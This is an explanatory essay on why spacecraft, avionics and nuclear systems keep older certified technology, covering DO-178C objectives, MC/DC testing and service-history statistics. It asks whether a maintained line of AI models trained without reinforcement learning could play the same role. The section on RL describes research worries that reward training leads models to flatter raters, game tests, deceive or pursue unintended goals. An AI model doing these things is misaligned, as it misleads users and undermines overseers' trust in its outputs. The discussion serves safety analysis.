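# Safety-critical sectors that keep older, certified technology, and whether AI could do the same

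## Older certified technology and the question it raises for AI

Aircraft, spacecraft, nuclear plants and medical devices often run on computers and software years behind the best on the market. Their operators often prefer the older version because it has a record of testing and use that the newer one lacks. This raises the question of whether some users of artificial intelligence could stay with models that are weaker than the best but easier to trust, and whether anyone would keep making such models for them.

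NASA's Orion capsule, which takes astronauts beyond Earth orbit, first flew, without a crew, in December 2014. Its flight computers ran on IBM PowerPC 750FX processors released in 2002. In CIO's *The Orion spacecraft is no smarter than your phone* (2014), Matt Lemke, a NASA manager for Orion's onboard electronics, rated the computer well below an ordinary laptop and about level with a smartphone. According to The Space Review's *What is Orion's technological significance?*, the prime contractor, Lockheed Martin, used the flight computer that Honeywell had built for the Boeing 787 airliner rather than develop a new one.

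Lemke wanted the old chip mainly because NASA knew how it failed. Radiation in space could make the processor stop and restart, but in tests it did no permanent damage. He said NASA could have used something newer, but the engineering to make it work properly would have cost a lot more.

Engineers can calculate how many spares they need only if a chip's failure rate has been measured. Lemke's team put the chance of one computer restarting at one in 3.7 missions, and the chance of a second going down during the roughly 20 seconds the first took to restart at one in 8,500. They weren't sure how bad the radiation would be, so they added a third computer, which brought the risk of losing all three at once to one in 1.87 million. For the longer missions to the Moon, Lemke's worst-case figures in NASA's *Radiation Shielding* (2018) were one in three for a single computer, one in 89 for two together,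 and one in 150,000 for four. NASA chose four, then added a fifth with separately written software in case one bug stopped the other four.

The 2014 flight had no restarts, and Lemke told Computerworld that the older technology deserved some of the credit. He was more careful in 2018, noting that several restarts would have fitted NASA's models just as well. One short flight couldn't prove much, and most of the confidence came from ground tests. *Artemis II's Fault-Tolerant Computer*, a post from April 2026, lists the same 750FX chip in the capsule that carried the Artemis II crew that month, 24 years after the chip's introduction.

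Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence others can check, that a system will behave acceptably. Checking that evidence can lead to open dispute, as it did with Orion's heat shield. Fortune (2026) reports that before Artemis II, former NASA engineer Charles Camarda publicly warned that the agency did not fully understand why the shield had cracked. NASA answered with flight data, ground tests and engineering models. The capsule then returned safely, but one safe return does not settle who was right about the cause.

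Certification is a regulator's formal acceptance that a particular version of a product meets the safety rules for a stated use. That decision ought to rest on assurance. *Orion spacecraft's avionics designed for reliability in deep space* (Cole, 2015) notes that Orion runs an operating system certified by the Federal Aviation Administration, the US regulator of civil aircraft. But approval for aircraft doesn't establish that a system is safe in deep space, and NASA still put every component through its own radiation, vibration, shock, vacuum and electromagnetic tests.

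Capability lag is the time or performance gap between the technology in use and the best available. The Orion spacecraft's lag was about 12 years in 2014 and has roughly doubled since. Because the comparison is with the best technology in any field, a machine can lag far behind and still lead its own field. NASA's *Avionics and Software* reports that Orion has more computing power than any earlier spacecraft built to carry people.

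A frozen version is one whose design, code or model weights (the numbers inside an AI model that training adjusts) don't change after approval. Orion's processor comes close, since Lemke said in ITPro's *Why cutting-edge spacecraft use ancient computers* that NASA doesn't change a processor without a compelling reason, and that he expected to keep this one through Artemis XII. The computer around it is less strictly frozen. After the first flight, engineers adjusted the circuit board so that machines could assemble it, hoping to cut the price of more than $1 million per computer by 20%.

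### Chosen lag, imposed lag and neglect

An old computer in a critical place doesn't show that anybody wanted it there. It may be there for quite different reasons:

- Chosen lag is a gap that users accept for the sake of evidence. NASA could have flown a newer processor in Orion and kept one whose failures it had already studied.
- Imposed lag is a gap that physics, rules or cost force on users. The New Horizons probe, launched in 2006, reached Pluto on a 12 MHz radiation-hardened chip based on a 1988 design, and nobody could replace it on the way.
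- Neglect is a gap that nobody decided on. A NASA-supported team at White Sands, New Mexico, took in data on a 1980s desktop computer because it lacked the time and money to replace it.

Most real cases are mixed. Cost was among Lemke's reasons too, so part of Orion's lag was imposed. Even the White Sands machine had an advantage. James Mason, a scientist who worked with it, recalled that it took five minutes to set up for a launch, while its replacement took weeks to configure. The team gave it up in 2015 only because a connector was failing.

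Orion also shows that users can choose how far behind current technology to stay, and in which systems. Some electronics are never upset by radiation, but Lemke said that a spacecraft built from them would have been technologically very old, not very capable and extremely expensive. NASA instead used newer parts that sometimes fail, and added spares. It applies its strict standard to the equipment that flies the spacecraft and keeps the crew alive, but accepts that the crew's laptops, which handle email and video calls, might burn out.

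Only a sector that chose to keep older technology sets a precedent for deliberately giving up capability in AI. A sector that would have upgraded if it could is weak evidence that anyone will turn down a better AI model.

### Models with and without reinforcement learning

Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text or other data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual score is the pretraining loss, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the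 correct token. A related measure, perplexity, is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in four would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options.

Most of a model's general ability starts with training a predictor on a very large body of data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that the other techniques in use mostly harness the intelligence that comes from this training.

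The second stage, post-training, makes the predictor useful. Its largest part is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In RL from human feedback, the score reflects which answers people prefer. In RL with verifiable rewards, it comes from a check, such as whether a sum is right or a program runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, lists skills this stage teaches, including solving science problems, writing code and acting as a helpful and honest assistant. Attempts can be long. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows data from one day of training at Microsoft AI in which the median software-engineering attempt took 93 minutes and 249 turns.

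Some researchers think RL makes models pursue goals because it scores outputs on what they bring about, such as whether a program runs or a human rater is pleased. In pretraining, by contrast, the text already exists, and a prediction's score doesn't depend on what it might lead to. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training a model to please therefore trains it to "care" about consequences, in the minimal sense that those consequences influence its outputs. If flattering the rater raises the score on many different tasks, training will strengthen flattery even though no developer asked for it, and the model may end up steering towards results that nobody intended.

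Kaplan has a practical version of the same worry. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he thinks relying more on RL may increase the risk of models departing from human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Leaving out RL might not remove the problem, because a model that learns to predict human writing also learns to imitate people who have goals and sometimes deceive. LawZero accepts this, and its proposed system, Scientist AI, also changes the data and the prediction task.

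A non-RL tier would be a maintained line of AI models trained without reinforcement learning (RL), kept for uses where assurance matters more than capability. Besides raw predictors, it could include models trained to copy human demonstrations, since this method, called supervised fine-tuning, involves no reward. Models trained to copy other models are harder to classify. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers use RL to train several specialist models and then train one final model to match them. A model could pick up behaviors from RL-trained teachers this way, so anyone who calls a model "non-RL" would have to account for its teachers too.

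Such a tier would lag, because the leading models now depend heavily on RL. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and 18 months of its gains came from post-training and RL alone. In a later SemiAnalysis estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic combined, reproduced by Lambert, pretraining falls from 67% of their computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and RL rise from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, but the shift is far too large for that to alter the conclusion.

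Kaplan's figures give some idea of the size of the gap. GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a composite measure of capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to RL. GPT-4.5, for which OpenAI scaled up pretraining about tenfold, scored 137, closing less than half of the 22-point difference. A model trained without any RL would probably lag further, since GPT-4o had itself been trained with some RL from human feedback.

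The tier could still improve, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's data as showing almost no progress in pretraining from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, and then a sharp improvement. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The data cover 13 models from one company, tested on a small sample of its own code. If the trend is real, models without RL will get better too. But RL-trained models start from the same improved predictors, so the gap could stay the same or grow.

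### The argument in five premises

The case for a non-RL tier argues by analogy that a lagging tier can be sustained in AI, as lagging technology is in the safety-critical sectors. The first of its five premises describes those sectors, and the other four are conditions that would have to hold for AI. If the first is false, a tier might still be workable, but the history of aircraft and reactors would give no reason to expect it. The tier fails or shrinks to a few special uses if any of the other four is false.

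1. The sectors accept weaker technology because it has safety evidence that newer technology lacks. The evidence here is historical. It includes the reasons that engineers and regulators gave at the time, and whether they had a newer option they could afford. What they did later is a useful test: if a sector upgrades soon after the newer technology earns its own evidence, then missing evidence was probably what held it back.

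2. A non-RL model could have such evidence where RL models do not. This calls for experiments, ideally on pairs of models that share the same pretraining and differ only in whether RL followed. Researchers would compare how often each deceives, games its tests or works towards an aim nobody gave it. They would also have to measure ordinary mistakes, because a model with no goals at all can still give a wrong dose. Theory matters as well, in particular any proof about what a training method can and cannot reward.

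3. The tier's tasks stay within a lagging model's reach. Lemke could say that Orion's processor had all the computing power the capsule needed, and a newer chip on the market does nothing to change that. For AI, the relevant evidence is how non-RL models perform on the particular jobs proposed for them, and whether those jobs get harder with time. Checking a document against a fixed rulebook may not. Defending a network against attackers who use the newest models almost certainly will.

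4. Someone bears or imposes the cost of the lag. Economic and legal evidence counts here: what buyers have paid for assurance, who is liable when a system fails, what insurers ask for, and whether a regulator can keep the stronger product out. With Orion, one public agency set the requirement and also paid the bill.

5. Supply can be maintained. The older sectors have a record of how long makers go on producing outdated parts and what happens when they stop. For AI the questions are whether developers will keep training and releasing models without RL, and whether they will repair old versions after most customers have moved on. OpenAI's treatment of GPT-4.5 is one early data point. It was the company's largest bet on pretraining at the time, and Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that OpenAI quietly retired it.

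## How avionics software is certified

Civil aviation is a good test of the first premise, which concerns why safety-critical sectors keep older technology, because its regulators spell out the evidence they want. DO-178C is the main document for software in avionics, the electronics on board an aircraft. RTCA, a US standards organisation, published it jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as one way, though not the only way, to show that software is fit to fly.

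*Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA report for the FAA, traces the DO-178 series back to 1982. The 1992 edition, DO-178B, was a complete rewrite. Work on its successor ran from 2005 to November 2011, and the committee had instructions to stay compatible with the old text unless it had good reason not to. Avionics developers therefore still work to rules that mostly date from 1992.

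### From the severity of a failure to a list of objectives

Certification starts with the aircraft and reaches the software later. Engineers list what each system does, such as holding a course or pumping fuel between tanks, and ask what would happen if the system stopped, did its job wrongly or acted when it shouldn't. Rushby (2011) points out in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that stopping is often the least serious of these failures.

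The rules then classify failures by the severity of their effects. A catastrophic failure would prevent continued safe flight and landing. A hazardous one would sharply reduce safety margins or leave the crew unable to do their work reliably. The less severe categories are major, minor and no effect. More severe failures must be rarer. The limit is about one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour for each catastrophic failure, 10⁻⁷ for each hazardous one and 10⁻⁵ for each major one. The design must also ensure that no single fault can cause a catastrophic failure.

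One explanation of the one-in-a-billion figure assumes a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about 10 million hours in total. It also assumes that each aircraft has 10 systems, each with 10 potentially catastrophic failures. If none of those 100 failures is to happen during the life of the fleet, each can occur at most about once in 10⁷ × 100 = 10⁹ hours. Some fleets now have thousands of aircraft, so the same calculation would give a stricter figure today, but regulators have kept the old one.

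Each piece of software has a design assurance level, from A to E, based on the worst failure it could cause. The level determines how many objectives the developer has to meet, such as showing that the code complies with its requirements. The developer is mostly free to choose how to meet them.

| Level | Worst result of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B (1992) | Objectives in DO-178C (2011) |
|---|---|---|---|
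| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |
| E | No effect | 0 | 0 |

Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools to avionics developers, gives the same DO-178C totals for levels A to C. Level A has only two more objectives than level B. One is a stricter test of coverage, explained below. The other concerns the compiler, which turns human-written source code into instructions for the processor. If the compiler adds instructions with no counterpart in the source, the developer has to check those too.

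From level C to level A, the number of objectives that require independent checking rises faster than the total number of objectives. By Rapita's count, someone other than the author must check 33 objectives at level A, 21 at level B and 8 at level C. (Other published counts are three lower at each level.) The FAA also delegates much of its own oversight to engineers it has approved who work for the manufacturers. That looks like a conflict of interest, though Rushby notes the counter-argument that insiders know the system better than outsiders would, and that the FAA can draw on far more of them.

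### Tracing requirements to code and back

An invented example is a horn that warns pilots who are about to land with the wheels up. The system requirement is to warn the crew when the aircraft is flying low with its landing gear up. A high-level software requirement makes this exact by stating that the horn must sound if the gear is up and the aircraft is below 500 feet, or if the crew presses a test switch. Programmers then write the code from low-level requirements, which add the necessary detail.

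Developers have to link every item in this chain to the items above and below it. These links can be followed down from a requirement to check whether it was implemented and tested, or up from a piece of code to see why it is there. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is extraneous. According to *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026), such code counts as a certification finding, a problem the developer has to resolve, even if it works.

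Suppose nobody had put the test switch in the requirements, and a programmer added it because it seemed useful. The engineers who assessed the horn's hazards would not have considered a horn that sounds on command. No test written from the requirements would press the switch, so nobody would know what it did during a real emergency. The programmer would have to remove the switch or get a requirement written for it, which safety engineers would then assess. Code that apparently can never run is also a concern because, as Rushby notes, experience has shown that it sometimes does run, in situations the requirements didn't anticipate.

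### The coverage test for level A

Tests written from requirements may not run all of the code, so developers also measure how much of it the tests cover. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself.

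The horn's decision has three conditions. Let A mean that the gear is up, B that the aircraft is below 500 feet and C that the crew is pressing the test switch. The horn should sound when "(A and B) or C" is true. Three conditions allow eight combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC:

| Test | A: gear up | B: below 500 feet | C: switch pressed | Horn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | sounds |
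| 2 | false | true | false | silent |
| 3 | true | false | false | silent |
| 4 | true | false | true | sounds |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the horn's response changes, so A affects the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 show it for C. Showing this for *n* independent conditions takes at least *n* + 1 tests, while testing every combination takes 2ⁿ. With ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

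Four tests can't catch every mistake that eight would, though. Suppose the programmer put the brackets in the wrong place and wrote "A and (B or C)". All four tests would still give the right answer and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But the test switch would do nothing with the gear down, so it wouldn't work on the ground, where a crew is most likely to press it. Replacing the fourth test with one in which the gear is down, the aircraft is low and the switch is pressed would expose the mistake and still satisfy MC/DC.

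According to Rushby, besides making testing thorough, MC/DC forces developers to write detailed requirements and exposes code that no requirement calls for. Developers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements specify branches in as much detail as the code does. If no requirement calls for a piece of code, no test reaches it, and the gap shows up in the coverage measurement. DO-178B did not state these purposes, so an applicant who replaced MC/DC with a newer method of thorough testing could lose both benefits without noticing.

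### What a change reopens

All this evidence applies to one version of the software, built with particular tools for a particular processor. When a programmer changes a line of code, the developer can use the links to find which requirements and tests the change affects, and concentrate the new work there. A new compiler is more disruptive because it may alter the machine instructions throughout the program.

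Developers could qualify the compiler, which means producing evidence that it is trustworthy. Rushby describes this as very onerous, and most compilers are not qualified. Developers instead test the executable code, the instructions that the processor runs. If a new compiler changes those instructions, the old test results no longer cover them. A new processor may need a different set of instructions, and it also changes the program's timing.

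When developers do qualify a tool, a companion document, DO-330, sets the rules for keeping that qualification valid. According to Zietsman, the qualification stands if the tool, its version and its environment all stay the same. If only the environment changes, the applicant has to show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the applicant works out what the change affects and requalifies those parts. In each case the applicant has to show that the old evidence still applies, and the regulator doesn't have to prove that anything has gone wrong.

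The FAA also certifies only complete aircraft and engines, because dangerous situations often arise from unexpected interactions between systems that seemed separate. A supplier can reuse evidence about software, such as an operating system, in later projects, but Rushby found no provision for certifying the software on its own. Strictly speaking, an "FAA-certified" operating system like Orion's is one whose evidence the FAA has accepted as part of a larger product.

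Multicore chips posed a different problem because they make a program's longest possible running time harder to predict. Engineers need to know this limit because a flight-control program has to produce its answer on time. They can bound it fairly well on a chip with one processor, or core, since only one program runs at any moment. A multicore chip can run several programs at once, but its cores usually share memory and the connections to it. A program on one core may have to wait while another core fetches data, so its running time depends on what unrelated software is doing.

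Aircraft designers had already faced a milder form of this problem when they began putting several functions on one shared computer. They had to ensure partitioning, so that a fault in one function can't spread to the others. The guidelines call for showing that each function works both alone and with the computer fully loaded. On a multicore chip, a full load can produce far more overlaps between programs than anyone could test.

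Dual-core desktop processors went on sale in 2005, but the FAA didn't publish formal guidance on multicore chips until 2024, two years after its European counterpart. In the meantime, regulators accepted designs case by case, and some developers switched off every core but one, losing most of the benefit of a multicore chip. Under the guidance, applicants have to identify how cores can interfere with each other and show that they have limited the effects.

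A supplier with an approved computer therefore has a strong reason to keep it even when a new one works better. The supplier has already paid for the old computer's evidence and would have to produce much of it again for the replacement. Rushby says that the process removes coding errors "at great cost", but the amount is hard to estimate because, he also says, the companies don't publish their internal data. Most of this lag is imposed on the individual supplier, since the rules and the cost of meeting them leave little choice, but it is closer to chosen for the sector as a whole because manufacturers and regulators wrote the standard together.

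Aviation does adopt new technology. Software-based ground-proximity warning systems have largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots fly a sound aircraft into the ground. Rushby reports that these crashes once caused half of all aviation deaths. Delays in approving technology that would make flying safer can therefore lead to deaths.

### The safety record and the 737 MAX

According to Rushby, investigators had not blamed software error for any crash in passenger service as of 2011. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) similarly claims that no recorded commercial crash resulted from a failure in software certified under the DO-178 standard. Whether the Boeing 737 MAX crashes contradict that claim depends on how "failure" is defined.

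Two 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a software function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. The software met its requirements, but the requirements were dangerous.

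The mistake began with the severity assessment. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. If Boeing had rated it catastrophic, the rule that no single fault may cause such a failure would have prevented the system from relying on one sensor. More evidence that the code met its requirements would not have helped. The redesigned software compares two sensors and pushes the nose down only once per event.

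So the claim is true only if software "failure" means departing from requirements. If it also includes correctly carrying out a dangerous requirement, the claim has been false since 2018.

Rushby had identified this weakness years earlier. In the incident reports he studied, essentially every flight-software failure came from bad requirements and none from programming errors. He also counted one accident with serious injuries, in 2008, when an Airbus A330 off Western Australia pitched down twice after its flight computers acted on false spikes in sensor data. More than 100 people were hurt. The computers had a filter for such spikes, but its designers hadn't foreseen that pattern.

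There is a further puzzle about how much safety the objectives deliver. The targets are rates of failure, yet the objectives concern correctness, and it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. Rushby's answer, which builds on work by Bertolino, Strigini and Littlewood, uses the chance that the software is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. Let *p* be the probability that the software is imperfect, and *q* the probability that it fails on a given occasion if it is imperfect. Perfect software never fails, so:

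P(failure) = *p* × *q*

Aircraft certification in effect sets *q* to 1 by assuming that imperfect software will fail. To reach 10⁻⁹, the objectives alone would then have to reduce *p*, the chance of imperfection, to one in a billion. Rushby doubts that they do. Judging by incidents as well as crashes, he thinks recent software may fail at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Manufacturers also test whole aircraft at length, which could plausibly bring *q* below 10⁻³. Level A would then account for a *p* of only about 10⁻⁴, since 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷. Rushby acknowledges that this estimate is rough and blurs failures per hour with failures per occasion.

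Even so, it suggests that much of aviation's good safety record comes from factors outside the standard. Rushby credits the investigation of every accident, the long experience of a small number of suppliers, close supervision by aircraft makers, and the 10 or 20 years between generations of aircraft. He worried that outsourcing was already weakening some of these safeguards. An industry that adopted the 71 objectives without them might be much less safe than aviation.

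### Standards and safety cases

The DO-178C standard requires the developer to produce the evidence on a set list, but doesn't require anyone to document why that evidence shows the software is safe. The main alternative is a safety case, in which the developer states what makes the system safe for a particular use, supplies evidence, and argues that the evidence supports that claim.

According to Rushby, standards draw on decades of shared experience and set minimum requirements, so a system developed to them is very likely to be adequately safe. People also build up skills and tools for working with a standard, which they can't do as well for a one-off safety case. But standards change slowly, and a general list of objectives may require too much in some places and too little in others. Because nobody has written out the argument that meeting the objectives makes a system safe, a gap in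 it can go unnoticed, and the regulator may approve an unsafe system that meets every objective.

A safety case can fit its system more closely, so it might give stronger assurance for less money. It also leaves more room for new designs. However, the assurance depends entirely on the quality of one argument. After a British Nimrod military aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found the aircraft's safety case worthless.

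The choice depends partly on the product. A common standard suits airliners because they resemble one another and change in infrequent steps. Medical devices vary much more, so Rushby thinks a common standard may not suit them as well. For aircraft, he would keep the standard and write out the argument behind it, so that anyone proposing a new method could see what it has to achieve.

Holloway and Graydon reconstructed much of DO-178C's unstated argument, working one level at a time from D up to A. They found that it depends on a separate safety assessment and on the system requirements, both of which come from outside the software process. A developer can meet every objective and still produce dangerous software if either is wrong, and Boeing got both wrong with MCAS.

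### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, which can cover every input within stated limits, whereas testing checks only the inputs that somebody tried. Some avionics developers were already using proofs under DO-178B, but Rushby reports that they had trouble getting credit for them. Much of the standard specifically called for tests, so developers who used proofs tended to have to run all the tests as well. DO-178C came with a supplement that allows credit for proofs, provided that the method can't miss an error of the kind it checks for. False alarms are allowed.

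Proofs have also taken a lot of work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) gives the example of CompCert, a compiler that researchers spent about three person-years proving correct. The proof of the seL4 operating-system kernel took 20 person-years.

The cost of formal verification appeared to fall sharply in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude wrote formal proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. A separate program checks every step of the proofs, so nobody has to trust Claude's reasoning.

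The team started with existing fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they automatically converted these tests into formal specifications. Claude then proved that no input up to 64 megabytes could crash the program. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

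These proofs are especially relevant to certification because they apply to the compiled instructions. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a similar project for the processors in most PCs and points out that a proof at this level doesn't depend on a bug-free compiler. If a supplier changed compilers, an AI model could try to prove the same properties for the new instructions. Successful proofs could replace some of the testing that now makes suppliers reluctant to change.

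The guarantees for the 123 proven libraries cover only 239 particular ways into them, on a mathematical model of one kind of processor and operating system, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET lists threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), separately loaded code and misbehaving hardware among the exclusions. The guarantees would therefore be of little help with multicore timing. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports that 105 million test runs of another proved program revealed no memory errors in the application code, but did reveal two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered.

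A program can also run without crashing and still do the wrong thing, as MCAS did. Claude went further in a few cases, proving for example that the Linux kernel's version of a common compression program matches its published specification, but in that case somebody had already written a good specification. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the bottleneck. They have a commercial interest in saying so, because they work for a company that sells verification, but the avionics record supports them, since Rushby found that nearly all the failures there came from the specification.

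Once regulators accepted them, cheaper proofs would probably shorten the part of the lag caused by rechecking code after a change of compiler or processor. They would help less with multicore timing and whole-aircraft approval. They could help with requirements if engineers also used formal methods to search them for dangerous cases, as Rushby recommends, but people would still have to judge which outcomes are dangerous and how pilots will react. Developers might spend the savings on larger programs instead of faster upgrades. Rushby cites a historical trend of flight software doubling in size every two years.

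If suppliers start upgrading much sooner once proofs take little effort to produce, that would support the first premise but make aviation a weaker precedent for a lasting lag.

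## What years of service can and cannot prove

DO-178C, the avionics standard, relies mostly on evidence that developers produce before a system enters service. Many people trust old technology for the simpler reason that it has worked for years, and companies make this argument to regulators too. Loebl (2013), in *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*, describes reviewing one such case for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A company wanted to use its software in new reactors because it had run for four or five decades without a failure.

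A version's service history is the record of its use and failures. A clean record is evidence that the version is reliable, but it usually proves much less than people expect.

### How much a clean record shows

Suppose that a piece of software has the same small chance of failing in every hour of use, and call that rate λ. The chance that it runs for *n* hours without failing is e^(−λ*n*). To get an upper bound on λ, find the rate at which a clean record would have been only 5% likely:

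e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After *n* hours of operation with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the software's failure rate is about 3/*n* per hour. If the true rate were higher, the software would have had a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in that time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*. A thousand hours without a failure therefore show, with 95% confidence, only that the software fails less than about three times per thousand hours.

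The table applies the rule to aviation's limits for major, hazardous and catastrophic failures. The fleet's 10,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, or 30 million hours in total.

| Highest acceptable failure rate per hour | Clean hours needed for 95% confidence | One unit running nonstop | Fleet of 10,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (major) | 300,000 | 34 years | 4 days |
| 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 1 year |
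| 10⁻⁹ (catastrophic) | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 100 years |

A large fleet can prove the lower targets quickly, but proving the highest one would take a century, with every aircraft flying the same version throughout. The bound falls only in proportion to time in service. If an airline industry of this size kept a version for 20 years instead of five, the bound would fall from 2 × 10⁻⁸ to 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is still five times too high. So service history alone can't justify keeping an old flight computer where a failure would be catastrophic.

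Adding up hours across a fleet also assumes that many short runs are as informative as one long run. Daniels and Tudor (2022) object in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that a million copies running for an hour each give no evidence about the second hour. In 2015, for example, Boeing found that a counter in the 787's generator controls would overflow after 248 days of continuous power and could shut down the aircraft's main electrical supply, a fault that no number of shorter runs would have revealed.

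### Why more testing doesn't close the gap

Developers can't easily get the missing hours from tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear. They thought cost would rarely allow more than 10 copies, and with 10, the average wait would be about 114,000 years.

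Faster tests help with some systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that the expected test time falls to about 1.3 years if a system handles one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test. But a flight-control system handles at least 10 inputs every second, so there is little idle time to skip. Computers have since become much cheaper, and developers can now simulate far more use. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the answers misses failures.

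Another idea is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as developers removed the first six bugs. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

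Reliability improves more slowly over time because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Fixing one of those faults makes almost no difference to reliability, and a careless fix can add a worse one.

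### What prior belief adds

Assessors usually know something about software before it runs, such as who wrote it and how carefully. Bayesian statistics combines this prior belief with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini began with an observer who knows nothing in advance. For that observer, after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another *t* clean hours is:

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

The software therefore has a 50% chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. After 1,000 hours without a failure, its chance of running another million without one is about one in a thousand.

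They then asked what an observer would need to believe before a 1,000-hour test to conclude afterward that the software had a 50% chance of running for a million hours. In one of their solutions, the observer had to put the chance at 46% before the test. The test raised it by only four percentage points, so nearly all the confidence came from what the observer already believed.

A good development method is one possible source, but its track record is limited too. If the method has succeeded on all *n* earlier projects and nothing else is known, its chance of succeeding on the next is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance of failure on the eleventh is one in 12.

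Testing works much better when the reliability target is modest. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, give the example of software that acts only on demand, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system. If it handles 4,602 realistic demands without failing, an assessor can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand demands on average. Software with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each demand would have only a 1% chance of handling all 4,602 without a failure, since 0.999^4,602 ≈ 0.01.

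Britain's Sizewell B reactor shows how a modest reliability target can make proof possible. Its software-based protection system was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant then found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. Regulators accepted that figure, and extensive tests later supported it with high confidence.

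Experts find it hard to express everything they believe as probabilities. Conservative Bayesian inference asks for only one or two statements and then assumes the worst case that fits them. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that software fails on fewer than one in 2,000 demands (0.0005). In the worst case, there is a 99% chance that the rate is exactly 0.0005 and a 1% chance that the software always fails. The overall chance of failure on the next demand could then be as high as:

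0.99 × 0.0005 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.0105

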